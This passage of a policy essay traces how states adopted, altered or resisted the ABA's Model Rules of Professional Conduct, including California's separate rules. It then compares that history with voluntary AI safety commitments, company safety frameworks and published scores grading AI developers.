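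They predicted that a private legislature will tend to reject serious reform. If competing interest groups lobby it, it will either fail to agree or adopt vague standards, such as a duty to act reasonably, and leave the courts to interpret them. If one group dominates, the legislature will produce precise rules that usually favour that group.

Schwartz and Scott admitted that their evidence was largely anecdote and impression, along with an informal reading of the Uniform Commercial Code. In a later reply to critics, *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures*, Schwartz argued that the theory had predicted the form of several later texts, including the precise rules in the code's revised article on secured lending, and that no critic had produced a rival theory that did as well. That is a fair point, but a handful of texts from one field is a small test.

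Neither article covers the ABA, whose House of Delegates is a different kind of body, but the theory fits the fight over client fraud fairly well. Trial lawyers were the best-organised group in 1983, and they got a precise, narrow exception to confidentiality. A committee of frontier AI developers would come even closer to having one dominant group, so the theory gives some reason to expect it to write precise rules that its members already meet. Schwartz and Scott thought private bodies should keep to technical subjects where society already agrees on the underlying values. That might include methods for testing AI models, but it would exclude the question of how much catastrophic risk the public should bear.

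In *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996) compared states' enactment of the Uniform Law Commission's proposals with the costs and benefits of uniformity in each subject. States tended to pass the acts for which uniformity was worth having. But the commission also proposed many acts for which it was not, and its influence got some of those passed. They concluded that relying on a central drafter may often be unnecessary and sometimes harmful.

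*Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1995) traced state laws on the limited liability company, a form of business that states introduced one by one. The laws became similar without a private drafter where similarity had net benefits, and the paper found no sign that states were merely copying each other. New York and Illinois likewise adopted versions of California's AI law without a private drafter.

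Geography may matter too. Smythe, in *Transaction Costs, Neighborhood Effects, and the Diffusion of the Uniform Sales Act*, studied an early commercial statute that 34 states adopted between 1906 and 1947. Smythe used hazard analysis, which estimates how various factors change the chance that a state without a law will adopt it in a given year. Adoption by neighbouring states was among the strongest influences, and manufacturers helped to win over a few early states. At a glance, the ABA's dates show no such pattern. All five of New York's neighbours had adopted the Model Rules by March 1999, almost ten years before New York did. Maine adopted them 23 years after New Hampshire, the only state it borders, which did so in January 1986. The reason may be that sellers of goods deal constantly with neighbouring states, while most lawyers in the 1980s did not.

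The Model Rules also differ from uniform acts in how often states alter what they adopt. Schwartz and Scott observed that states often reject the Uniform Law Commission's proposals but commonly enact the ones they like as written. By contrast, every state has adopted the Model Rules in some form, and almost every state has rewritten parts of them.

### Which rules states left alone

Under Rule 2.1, a lawyer must "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". The advice may cover moral, economic, social and political considerations as well as the law. The great majority of states adopted this rule unchanged. Minnesota's version (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Rule 2.1 Advisor*) adds only the word "the" to the ABA text (as reproduced in University of Houston Law Center, *Counselor*).

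Nearly every state altered Rule 1.15, which covers how lawyers look after clients' money and property. The rule requires lawyers to keep clients' money apart from their own and to keep records of it. Every jurisdiction has adopted the essence of the rule, according to the law firm Hinshaw's *Newly Adopted ABA Model Rule 1.15 Offers Guidance* (2010), but the details differ. Washington, D.C. requires lawyers to deposit the money with an "approved depository", a term the District defines in its own court rules, according to the D.C. Bar's *Rule 1.15*. In Minnesota, a state board decides which books lawyers must keep, and its list is an appendix to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* (2005).

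The changes to Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, go deeper. Creamer said in 2009 that every state had revised it in some way. By Creamer's count, 33 jurisdictions followed the ABA and let a lawyer reveal a client's plan to hurt someone, 14 required the lawyer to reveal it, and four forbade it. A lawyer could therefore lose their licence in one state for a disclosure that another state requires. Montana kept the ABA's exception for death and serious injury, but its other exceptions are "significantly different", according to training material from the Montana Judicial Branch.

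Disagreement over values explains which Model Rules states changed better than the usefulness of uniformity does. States left Rule 2.1, on candid advice, alone because it is vague and hard to object to. They changed Rule 1.6, on confidentiality, because they disagree about when a client's secrets should give way to someone else's safety. Ribstein and Kobayashi found that states copied uniform acts most closely where uniformity was most useful, but on that basis states should have copied Rule 1.6 more closely than Rule 2.1. Stephen Gillers, a law professor at New York University, named confidentiality and conflicts of interest as the two subjects on which differences between states most often trouble travelling lawyers, whereas small differences in the duty to give candid advice would trouble nobody. An AI safety code would have both vague and contested provisions, and states would probably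 adopt a duty to "assess catastrophic risk" with fewer changes than a rule on when to withhold a model.

### Technology competence

Later amendments have also spread unevenly. In 2012 the House of Delegates amended comment 8 on Rule 1.1, the rule on competence. The comment already advised lawyers to keep up with legal developments, and the delegates added "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology", a change that drew almost no objections.

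*40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*, legal journalist Bob Ambrogi's running list on LawSites, lists 40 states that have the duty. Delaware adopted it first, in January 2013. Excluding Montana, for which Ambrogi gives no date, 21 states had it by the end of 2015, and Oklahoma became the 25th in September 2016. Hawaii was the most recent state to adopt it, in August 2021, and the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico followed in 2025. The ten states not on the list include New Jersey, the first state to adopt the Model Rules.

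Ambrogi's early counts were too low. LawSites published *11 states have adopted ethical duty of technology competence* (2015) in March of that year, but the dates in the later list suggest that 14 states had adopted the duty by then.

Some of the 40 adoptions are also weaker than they look. In New York, the state bar association, a voluntary body, adopted the comment. Minnesota is on the list, but its supreme court has stated that it prints the comments for convenience and does not approve them. California, by contrast, already had much of the duty before it joined the list in 2021. A 2015 state bar opinion, which cited the ABA's comment, required lawyers in litigation to understand electronic evidence or work with someone who does. Puerto Rico's court went further than the ABA by making technological competence a separate rule, Rule 1.19, after asking for a text that covered the use of artificial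 intelligence.

### Harassment and discrimination

Rule 8.4 lists kinds of professional misconduct. In August 2016 the House added paragraph (g), which covers harassment and discrimination "related to the practice of law" on any of eleven grounds, including race, sex, religion, disability and gender identity. It applies if the lawyer knew, or reasonably should have known, that the conduct was harassment or discrimination.

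Todd (2024), in *Discrimination & Harassment*, recounts that two ABA bodies proposed a rule on bias in 1994 and that opposition within the profession defeated it. In 1998 the ABA settled for a comment, which covered only bias that a lawyer showed while representing a client and that harmed the administration of justice. According to the ABA Journal, Myles Lynk of the ABA's ethics committee told the delegates in 2016 that comments "are not themselves binding", and hoped that a full rule would make the states' versions more uniform. About half of all jurisdictions already had their own rules on bias.

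Opponents argued that the new paragraph was a speech code. Conduct related to the practice of law can include a lecture, a panel discussion or an argument at a bar association dinner, so a lawyer who expressed an unpopular view on religion or sexuality might face a complaint. Blackman (2019), in *ABA Model Rule 8.4(g) in the States*, called the rule "an unlawful form of viewpoint discrimination", meaning that it would punish speech for the view it expresses, and suggested three changes to the comments to better protect speech. The attorneys general of Texas, South Carolina, Louisiana and Tennessee concluded that the rule was unconstitutional. The Texas attorney general also found it vague and noted that the state already had a narrower rule.

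Supporters replied that Rule 8.4(g) was never meant to restrict opinions. In a 2020 opinion, the ABA's ethics committee wrote that lawyers remain free to express their views on matters of public concern. Todd adds that the rules have always restricted what lawyers may say about some subjects, such as clients' secrets, pending trials and their own services. In the ABA Journal's *States split on new ABA Model Rule limiting harassing or discriminatory conduct*, Deborah Rhode, a Stanford scholar of legal ethics, defended paragraph (g) as "largely what is a symbolic statement". Enforcement has been rare. Washington Lawyer (2024), the D.C. Bar's magazine, cites a survey of 3,000 public disciplinary cases that found five under rules like 8.4(g), four of them for physical sexual harassment. This is good evidence against the fear that disciplinary panels would punish opinions, but weaker evidence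 on whether the rule discourages speech, because disciplinary cases don't include lawyers who decided to keep quiet.

By late 2024 at least 14 states had adopted the paragraph or changed their rules along its lines, and nine had debated and rejected it, according to Washington Lawyer. Vermont was the first to adopt it, in 2017, and added colour, ancestry and place of birth to the protected grounds. South Carolina's supreme court refused it the same year without giving reasons.

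Sources disagree about which states adopted Rule 8.4(g). Washington Lawyer lists Pennsylvania among the adopters, while Montoya's *The Past, Present, and Future of ABA Model Rule 8.4(g)* lists it among the states that declined. Pennsylvania's supreme court did adopt a version. Zachary Greenberg, a lawyer who quoted offensive language from court opinions in his First Amendment classes, then sued. A federal judge held the rule unconstitutional, but in August 2023 an appeals court found that Greenberg lacked standing because the rule covered only knowing or intentional harassment of a person.

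Idaho's lawyers voted for a version of the rule twice. The first won 62 per cent of the vote in 2017, but the Idaho Supreme Court rejected it in 2018 and encouraged the bar to try a narrower text. The bar then limited the rule to conduct that was unlawful, severe or pervasive, and 67 per cent of those voting approved. In January 2023 the court rejected that version too, finding it vague, overbroad and closer to Pennsylvania's rule than to one that Colorado's courts had upheld. The appeals court ruled on Pennsylvania's rule seven months later. Montoya thinks Idaho may yet adopt an even narrower version.

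Opponents had many chances to stop Model Rule 8.4(g) because state courts usually invite public comment before adopting a model rule. Arkansas's court did so in 1985, and nobody objected. The Christian Legal Society's *ABA Model Rule 8.4(g)* page records that the society, an association of Christian lawyers, filed a letter of opposition in every state where it knew of an open comment period. *What is ABA Model Rule 8.4(G)?* (2021) describes the effort to persuade states to reject the rule as a "crusade". The ABA needed only one vote in its own House to make the paragraph a model rule, but supporters have to win fifty separate decisions to make it law across the country, and a determined national group can contest every one.

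The episode also fits poorly with Schwartz and Scott's theory, which would lead us to expect the House of Delegates to resist reform. Instead, the House passed a change that went too far for many states.

### Non-lawyer ownership

Under Model Rule 5.4, lawyers may not share fees with non-lawyers or practise in a firm that non-lawyers partly own. Supporters of the ban worry that investors would press lawyers to put profit ahead of clients. Critics think outside money could make legal services cheaper and easier to get.

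The ABA has kept its ban on non-lawyer ownership of law firms, but a few jurisdictions have departed from it. The District of Columbia has allowed some non-lawyer ownership since 1991. Arizona abolished its ban in 2020. Utah permits firms with non-lawyer owners only inside a regulatory "sandbox", a programme in which the state approves and monitors each business. According to LawSites, the only other exception as of June 2025 was Puerto Rico, so two of the fifty states had departed from the model.

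Puerto Rico lets non-lawyers own up to 49 per cent of a law firm, but they may contribute only money, not services such as marketing. Lawyers must run the firm, tell clients about the outside owner, and report the owner's investments and profits to the supreme court every January. The firm must also provide free legal help to poor people. The court's drafting committee had not recommended any of these rules, and the court did not explain why it adopted them, but it promised to review the results within three years.

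Justice Luis Estrella Martínez dissented. The court can discipline lawyers but not investors, so an investor could influence legal decisions without being ethically accountable to anyone. Estrella Martínez would have waited to see how Arizona, Utah and the District of Columbia fared. One advantage of adopting a code state by state is that cautious states can see how a change works elsewhere before making it themselves.

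### Client fraud and the SEC

The ABA's biggest reversal, on client fraud, came when a federal regulator began to write rules for lawyers. In July 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which ordered the SEC to set minimum standards of conduct for lawyers who practise before it. The SEC issued them in January 2003. Under these standards, a lawyer who finds evidence of a serious violation at a client company must report it to the company's chief legal officer or chief executive, and then to the board if they do not respond properly. The lawyer may also reveal confidences to the SEC to prevent serious financial harm to the company or its investors.

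The SEC originally proposed stricter rules, under which an outside lawyer whose warnings a company ignored would in some cases have had to resign and notify the SEC. The bar objected strongly. The SEC left that requirement out of the final rules but kept the proposal open for further comment, so the bar knew the SEC could still adopt it.

In 2001 the House of Delegates rejected an exception for financial fraud that the Ethics 2000 Commission had proposed. In August 2003 it narrowly approved a nearly identical one. The new exception resembles the one Kutak's commission proposed in 1981, but it applies only if the client used the lawyer's services to commit the crime or fraud. The arguments had changed little between the two votes, but the SEC's rules applied to securities lawyers in every state regardless of the ABA's position, and the ABA risked losing more of its authority over the subject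 if it kept refusing.

Many states acted before the ABA. Arkansas had let lawyers reveal any planned crime, including criminal fraud, since 1986. The 2003 amendment therefore brought the national model closer to rules that some states already had, much as the 1908 Canons had followed Alabama's code.

This is the clearest case of a public body getting the ABA to change its position where its members' interests diverged from the public's. The SEC had the backing of a statute and a stricter rule in reserve. A private AI safety code might need similar pressure on the points where safety is expensive for developers.

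### How long amendments take

The technology comment took about four years to reach half the states, almost as long as the complete code took in the 1980s, although it added only one phrase and met little opposition. A text's length evidently has little to do with the delay. State courts tend to revise their rules in batches, so an amendment that arrives just after one batch may wait a long time for the next.

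West Virginia lawyers, for example, waited twelve years for one ABA amendment and two for another. In April 2014 the West Virginia Judiciary (2014) published a complete set of revised rules for comment, including changes the ABA had made in 2002, such as a rule on duties to prospective clients. In September the state's supreme court also approved the technology comment, which the ABA had adopted in 2012. In Illinois, a joint committee of the state's two largest bar associations completed its *Revised Final Report* (ISBA/CBA Joint Committee on Ethics 2000, 2004) in January 2004, and the new rules took effect in 2010.

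Some amendments take even longer. In 2002 the ABA barred lawyers from starting a sexual relationship with a client. More than twenty years later, New Jersey's supreme court was still considering whether to adopt that rule, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch*. Lawyers can live with such delays because most of their duties change slowly, but the delays would be a serious defect in an AI safety code, where even an unopposed correction might take four years to reach half the states.

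To avoid falling behind again, Puerto Rico's court created a permanent committee to follow the ABA's changes and recommend amendments. The ABA's delegates approved the new Rule 1.14 on February 9, 2026, according to the American Bar Association, less than six weeks after Puerto Rico's version of the old rule took effect.

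## 1928 to 2018: California's separate rules for lawyers

California had enforceable rules for lawyers four decades before the ABA wrote a code that could serve the same purpose. The legislature created the State Bar of California in 1927 as a public corporation within the judicial branch. The next year, the state supreme court approved the bar's first Rules of Professional Conduct, effective May 24, 1928, according to the State Bar of California's *Previous Rules of Professional Conduct*. Lawyers who broke these rules could be disbarred. The ABA's Canons were then twenty years old, but in most states only the bar association had adopted them, by resolution.

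The two bodies also wrote their codes for different purposes. David Carr, a California ethics lawyer, explains in *Model Rule 8.3* that the ABA has always meant its codes both to guide lawyers and to support discipline, while California's rules have been simple commands written for enforcement. Every California edition since 1928 has referred lawyers to other sources, including the ABA's work, for broader guidance.

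The court approved the first complete revision effective January 1975, a little over five years after the ABA's 1969 code. Work on the next revision began in 1985, while other states were adopting the Model Rules. It took effect in May 1989, with further changes in September 1992. Each time, California updated its own text. Most states already had an ABA code for the Model Rules to replace, but California did not.

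### The duty to keep secrets

Three bodies make the law of legal ethics in California. The State Bar's board adopts rules, which become binding once the state supreme court approves them, and the legislature passes statutes that also bind lawyers. The most important statute, section 6068(e) of the California Business and Professions Code, requires a lawyer to "maintain inviolate the confidence" of a client and to preserve the client's secrets "at every peril to himself or herself".

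Until 2004 the section had no written exception, even for a client who planned to kill someone. The bar tried to create one by court rule, but withdrew its first proposal in 1987 after the supreme court asked questions about it, and the court rejected another in 1993, according to Horvitz & Levy's *California Supreme Court must gear up* (2010). The Daily Journal's *Client Privilege Refuses to Yield, Even for Death* (September 1998) reported that the court had turned the idea down for the third time. The court may have refused because a rule with an exception would have contradicted the statute. Soon after the ABA voted in 2001 to widen its own exception, law professor Kevin Mohr's *California's Duty of Confidentiality* described California's duty as the strictest of any state.

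The legislature finally changed the statute with *AB 1101* (2003). The Assembly gave the bill final approval by 75 votes to 1, and the governor signed it that October. The court adopted a matching rule in 2004. A lawyer may now reveal a confidence to prevent a crime that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, but is never required to. The lawyer must first try to talk the client out of the crime, if that is reasonable, and may reveal no more than necessary.

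This was sixteen years after the bar first proposed an exception. The bar had kept asking for one and the court had kept refusing, which does not fit the usual picture of a bar guarding its clients' secrets against outsiders. The delay also shows that a model code for courts had limited power in California, since even a court that liked the ABA's confidentiality rule would probably have needed the legislature's help to adopt it.

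### The first commission

In 2001 the State Bar appointed a commission to revise the rules and remove unnecessary differences from other states. Its members went through the Model Rules word by word for nine years. They held seven public hearings, asked for comments six times and received 530, according to the California Bar Journal's *Finally, ethics rules head to high court*. Early in 2009 they were told to use the ABA's wording wherever possible. In 2010 the bar's board approved 67 rules that followed the ABA's format and numbering but still differed from the Model Rules in twelve key areas, including four related to fees.

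Three commission members dissented from the whole project. JoElla Julien was the only member representing the public and had served on the previous commission, which revised the same rules in 18 months. In *Separately Written Commission Member Dissents to the Commission's Overall Recommendations* (2010), Julien wrote that the instruction to harmonise with the ABA was "what got us in trouble", that the old rules needed some updating but had no serious flaws, and that most lawyers would never read the new comments. Kurt Melchior and Jerome Sapiro, both lawyers, complained in a joint dissent that 29 pages of rules and comments had grown to at least 99. The proposed rule on conflicts of interest alone had 38 comments.

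Melchior and Sapiro also objected to the ABA's wording. California's existing rule required written consent from each client before a lawyer took on clients whose interests conflicted. The ABA's test also depends on whether there is a "significant risk" that a lawyer's other responsibilities will leave a client's representation "materially limited". One of them searched for cases across the country that used both phrases and found 26. In every case, the court had repeated the words and announced a result without explaining what they meant. The dissenters also did not think the Model Rules deserved such deference. One of them had been an ABA delegate for twenty years and was sure that its House of Delegates had never examined the text as closely as the California commission had.

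The majority also departed from the ABA by declining to recommend Rule 1.3, the one-sentence duty of diligence, because California already treated diligence as part of competence. Thirty professors of legal ethics objected in writing, including Geoffrey Hazard, who had been the chief drafter of the Model Rules. They argued that competence is about skill and diligence is about paying attention. The commission replied that there was no evidence the bar had ever been unable to discipline a lawyer for neglect, according to the State Bar of California's *Summary of Rules and Concepts Considered But Not Recommended for Adoption* (2010).

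In July 2011 the bar sent the supreme court six of the 67 rules, most of them about advertising, to try out a format for presenting the rest, according to the California Bar Journal's *New professional conduct rules go to the Supreme Court*. Three years later the court had approved none. On August 11, 2014, the bar's chief executive, Joseph Dunn, asked for the rules back, writing that the bar's staff lacked the information to explain to the court why the board had approved them. The court agreed on September 19 and told the bar to appoint a second commission, according to the California Bar Journal's *Second commission to be appointed for attorney ethics rules revision*. Members of the first commission were "deeply upset", DeBenedictis (2014) reports in *Supreme Court rejection of new discipline rules frustrates members of revision panel*.

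Richard Zitrin, a law professor, did not believe Dunn's explanation. In *State Bar Intrigue Shows Little Concern for Transparency* (2014), he pointed out that two of the project's key staff had voluminous records of the reasoning, and that the problem was too much documentation. He also asked whether the court had encouraged the letter. In Carr's account, the court simply rejected the rules because they were not clear, enforceable disciplinary standards. That reading is plausible because the court told the next commission it wanted minimum standards for discipline, with few comments and nothing purely aspirational, which is close to what the dissenters had asked for in 2010.

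### The second commission and the 2018 order

Under its charter, printed in the State Bar of California's *Second Commission for the Revision of the Rules of Professional Conduct*, the new commission had to start instead from California's current rules. It was to remove unnecessary differences between those rules and the ones used by "a preponderance of the states", in some cases by relying on the Model Rules, to promote a national standard where possible. The commission's advisers included a liaison from the supreme court. The bar submitted 70 rules on March 30, 2017, one day before the court's deadline.

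The California Supreme Court's *Order re Request for Approval of Proposed Amendments* (2018), issued on May 10, approved 27 rules as submitted and 42 with modifications, and denied one. Many of the modifications were as small as a comma or an asterisk. The 69 approved rules took effect on November 1, 2018, for more than 250,000 lawyers. Rule 1.3, approved as submitted, established the duty of diligence that Hazard and the other professors had sought eight years earlier. The rules also kept one aspirational provision, a comment encouraging lawyers to give at least fifty hours of free legal work a year.

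The new rules use the ABA's numbering and order, but much of their content predates them. Of the 69 rules, 51 have a counterpart in the previous California rules, according to a State Bar of California table. Several of the other 18 put existing law into a rule. For instance, courts had already held that lawyers owe confidentiality to people who consult them and then hire someone else.

California also kept its own standards on fees and competence. The Model Rules forbid unreasonable fees, while California forbids only "unconscionable" ones, which are harder to prove. Under the ABA's competence rule, a lawyer can face discipline for a single careless mistake. California disciplines lawyers only for worse conduct, such as recklessness or repeated failures, on the theory that a client harmed by one simple mistake should sue for malpractice.

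### Four rules compared

| Subject | ABA Model Rules | California |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality (1.6) | Lawyers may speak up to prevent death or serious injury, and some serious financial frauds | Lawyers may speak up only to prevent a crime likely to cause death or serious injury |
| Clients with diminished capacity (1.14) | Lawyers may act to protect a client at risk, for example by seeking a guardian | No rule |
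| Discrimination (8.4(g) in the ABA's text, 8.4.1 in California's) | Covers conduct related to the practice of law, even if no other law forbids it | Covers only conduct that other laws forbid, and exempts protected speech |
| Reporting other lawyers (8.3) | Lawyers must report serious misconduct | No duty until 2023 |

The *Drafting Team Report and Recommendation* (Zipser, Brown and colleagues, 2015) records that the second commission's drafters voted unanimously to keep the existing approach to confidentiality. The court approved their rule as submitted. California therefore has no equivalent of the ABA's exception for financial fraud, which the House of Delegates fought over from 1981 to 2003.

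Rule 1.14 was the only proposal based on a Model Rule that the court rejected outright, according to Hinshaw's *California Adopts New Rules of Professional Conduct* (2018). The justices gave no reason. The ABA's version lets a lawyer reveal some of a client's confidences to protect the client, which is hard to reconcile with section 6068(e).

California wrote a narrower discrimination rule than the ABA's and had less trouble with it. Hinshaw notes that Rule 8.4.1 covers how lawyers treat clients and run their firms, and that it relies on state and federal law to define what is unlawful. The court still expanded the bar's power to act by removing the previous rule's requirement that another tribunal find discrimination first. Lawyers under investigation must also tell the bar about any lawsuit over the same conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Approves Stricter Rules on Lawyer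 Harassment, Bias* (2018). Idaho's supreme court, by contrast, rejected even a narrowed version of the ABA's rule.

The duty to report other lawyers, which opponents called the "snitch rule", met the most resistance. The first commission voted six to five, with one abstention, to recommend a modified version, but the bar's board dropped it. In 2016 the second commission's drafters also opposed it. They thought lawyers would struggle to judge which violations were serious enough to report, and might press clients to waive confidentiality in order to comply.

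The politics of a reporting duty changed when the public learned that Tom Girardi, a celebrated Los Angeles trial lawyer, had stolen millions of dollars from clients. The court adopted the duty in 2023. Carr had argued beforehand that this would miss the point, because the bar already knew about the allegations against Girardi and had failed to investigate them properly. Carr added that states with the ABA's rule rarely enforce it. These are good reasons to doubt that a reporting duty would have stopped Girardi, but weaker reasons for having no duty at all, since a complaint from another lawyer may be harder to ignore than one from a client.

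### Did the model win?

There is a reasonable case that the ABA's template eventually worked in California. The state held out for 35 years, then adopted the ABA's numbering, its test for conflicts of interest and its duty to supervise junior lawyers. It also adopted the ABA's ban on starting a sexual relationship with a client. California's previous rule had covered only relationships that involved coercion or a demand for sex, or that made the lawyer's work incompetent. On this point California, the last state to adopt rules based on the ABA's, was closer to the ABA's text than New Jersey, which had been the first. The reporting duty California added in 2023 brought its rules closer still.

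The history of the two commissions suggests otherwise. The draft that started from the ABA's text took nine years to write and never became law, while nearly all of the draft that started from California's own rules did. The California justices also seem to have cared more about other states than about the ABA. They objected to unnecessary differences from what most states did, and the Model Rules were relevant because most states used them. By 2014 the ABA's text had become the common reference point, and it would have remained so even if nobody in California had admired the drafting.

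California adopted the ABA's format and a fair number of its rules, but did not follow the ABA on the rules Californians cared about most. The result is much like New York's. A private drafter might still be pleased with it, because someone who knows the Model Rules can now quickly find California's position on any subject and see where it differs.

### What the separate rules cost

Most of the evidence on the burden of California's separate rules is testimony from lawyers, and nobody in the debate quantified it. Melchior and Sapiro came closest. They doubted that the lawyers who came from other states to practise in California in a given year amounted to even a tenth of the state's 227,000 active lawyers. They argued that conforming to the ABA rules would help these visitors but force everyone else to relearn the rules. Their figure for visitors was a guess, and their argument leaves out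 California lawyers who work in other states and firms with offices in several states. The basic point is sound, but it depends on California's size. In a small state with many visiting lawyers, the same comparison could favour the ABA rules.

It would also be different for frontier AI developers, because almost every company that had to learn California's AI rules would also have to learn any other state's.

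California's rule numbering caused some of the difficulty for visiting lawyers. Hinshaw expected the 2018 rules to make it easier for them to find the California rule that matched their home state's. California could have provided that benefit in 1989 just by renumbering its rules.

Securities lawyers had a more serious problem. After 2003, SEC rules allowed them to report a client's fraud to the agency, but section 6068(e) required them to keep it secret, so a California lawyer who reported fraud risked breaking state law. The State Bar's Corporations Committee examined this conflict in *Conflicting Currents*. The 2018 rules did not resolve it because they left the state's duty of confidentiality unchanged.

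The attempt to conform also took a lot of time and work. DeBenedictis (2014) noted in *Effort to update California lawyer discipline rules nearing 15 years* that the ABA completed its Ethics 2000 revision in almost five years. California did not finish its own until 2018. Dozens of volunteers worked on a draft that the court never approved. Meanwhile, the old rules stayed largely unchanged, which delayed improvements unrelated to the ABA.

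There is even less evidence of how the separate rules affected clients. The lack of a diligence rule apparently did not harm them, if the first commission was right that the bar could already punish neglect. California's confidentiality rule could harm them, and Blawg401, a legal ethics blog, gives the example of a client who threatens suicide. In most states a lawyer may warn someone, because the exception to confidentiality covers any likely death. California's exception requires a crime, and attempted suicide is not a crime there, so the lawyer may have to stay silent. Before 2004, the statute had no exception even for a planned murder.

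These may be the gravest harms in this history, but they come from the requirements of California's rule, and a state can adopt the Model Rules and still write its own strict confidentiality rule. In 2009 a few jurisdictions still forbade lawyers to reveal a client's plan to hurt someone. California had allowed lawyers to do so since 2004 if the plan was a serious enough crime.

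## 2023 to 2025: voluntary AI safety commitments and the EU Code of Practice

AI developers' first shared safety promises had about the same legal standing as the ABA's 1908 Canons. Companies endorsed them publicly, but nobody could punish a company for breaking them. Governments secured two sets of promises, companies wrote their own policies, and one developer drafted a proposal for lawmakers. A state could have used any of these texts as a model. Only the European Union's Code of Practice was backed by a law.

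### The White House commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find dangerous behaviour, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining commitments were to label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change.

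The voluntary commitments that the White House published in July 2023 were three pages long. They applied only to models more powerful than any released by then, and they created no penalties and no way to monitor the companies. They were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and they outlived Biden's executive order on AI, which the next administration rescinded. The White House obtained a new set of voluntary commitments in September 2026.

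In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether the sixteen signatories had kept their commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House's wording, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple, the last to sign, scored 13.

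Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results, and the individual scores fit the lower figure. Some signatories hardly develop models, so promising to protect model weights made little sense for them. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling sound and images. But half the companies made no models that produce either, and most of those got full marks by default. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had demonstrably arranged to share non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

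The scores measure disclosure better than conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they had good reason to keep security details private, so some of the zeros may be unfair. Other scores were generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse material. Even a perfect score would not show that a company had changed its behaviour because of the commitments.

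Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment and require companies to report on their progress. The White House text often contained little they could check. One clause commits companies "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to see how anyone could prove a breach. In the terms of the ABA's 1969 code, most of the commitments were ethical considerations and few were disciplinary rules.

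### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, first proposed company safety frameworks in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company drafts its own framework and can revise it.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen companies to promise that each would publish a framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The UK government announced that, in extreme cases, the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. The signatories included OpenAI, Microsoft, Samsung, France's Mistral, China's Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. More companies had joined by February 2025, according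 to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

That last promise was much stronger than anything in the White House text, but the companies reserved the right to change their approaches. Under the wording reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, these "may evolve in the future", provided the companies explain the changes publicly. A company could therefore weaken its framework and still keep its promise, and if it broke the promise, it risked only its reputation.

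The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the signatories, reported in February 2025 that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, had missed some part of the commitment. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published frameworks and the signatories that have yet to publish one.

The frameworks that companies did publish committed them to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and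 they often left unclear who would decide. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

This was a demanding test. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and one of them had helped devise the standard they applied. They scored what companies had written down, so a company with careful practices but a vague document would score badly.

Their most useful finding for drafters of a model code is that a framework combining the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. A drafter could build a fairly strong text from clauses that at least one developer had already accepted. But no developer has accepted all of them, and some might object to the combined burden.

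### The scores in 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, regularly asks outside experts to grade developers. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. The table compares the companies' scores with those in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). An A+ is 4.3 and an F is 0.

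| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Published a safety framework | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 (C+) | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 (C) | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 (C) | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 (D+) | Yes | Refused |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 (D-) | No | No public position |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 (D-) | No | No public position |
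| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 (F) | Yes | Signed the safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 (F) | No | No public position |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | No | Signed |

Most of the differences are small, and the institute changed some of its indicators between the two editions. The exception is xAI, whose score fell by almost half. The reviewers found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

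Signing a commitment does not reliably predict a company's grade. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code but came last, and it still had not published a framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline. Meta refused to sign the EU code and came fourth.

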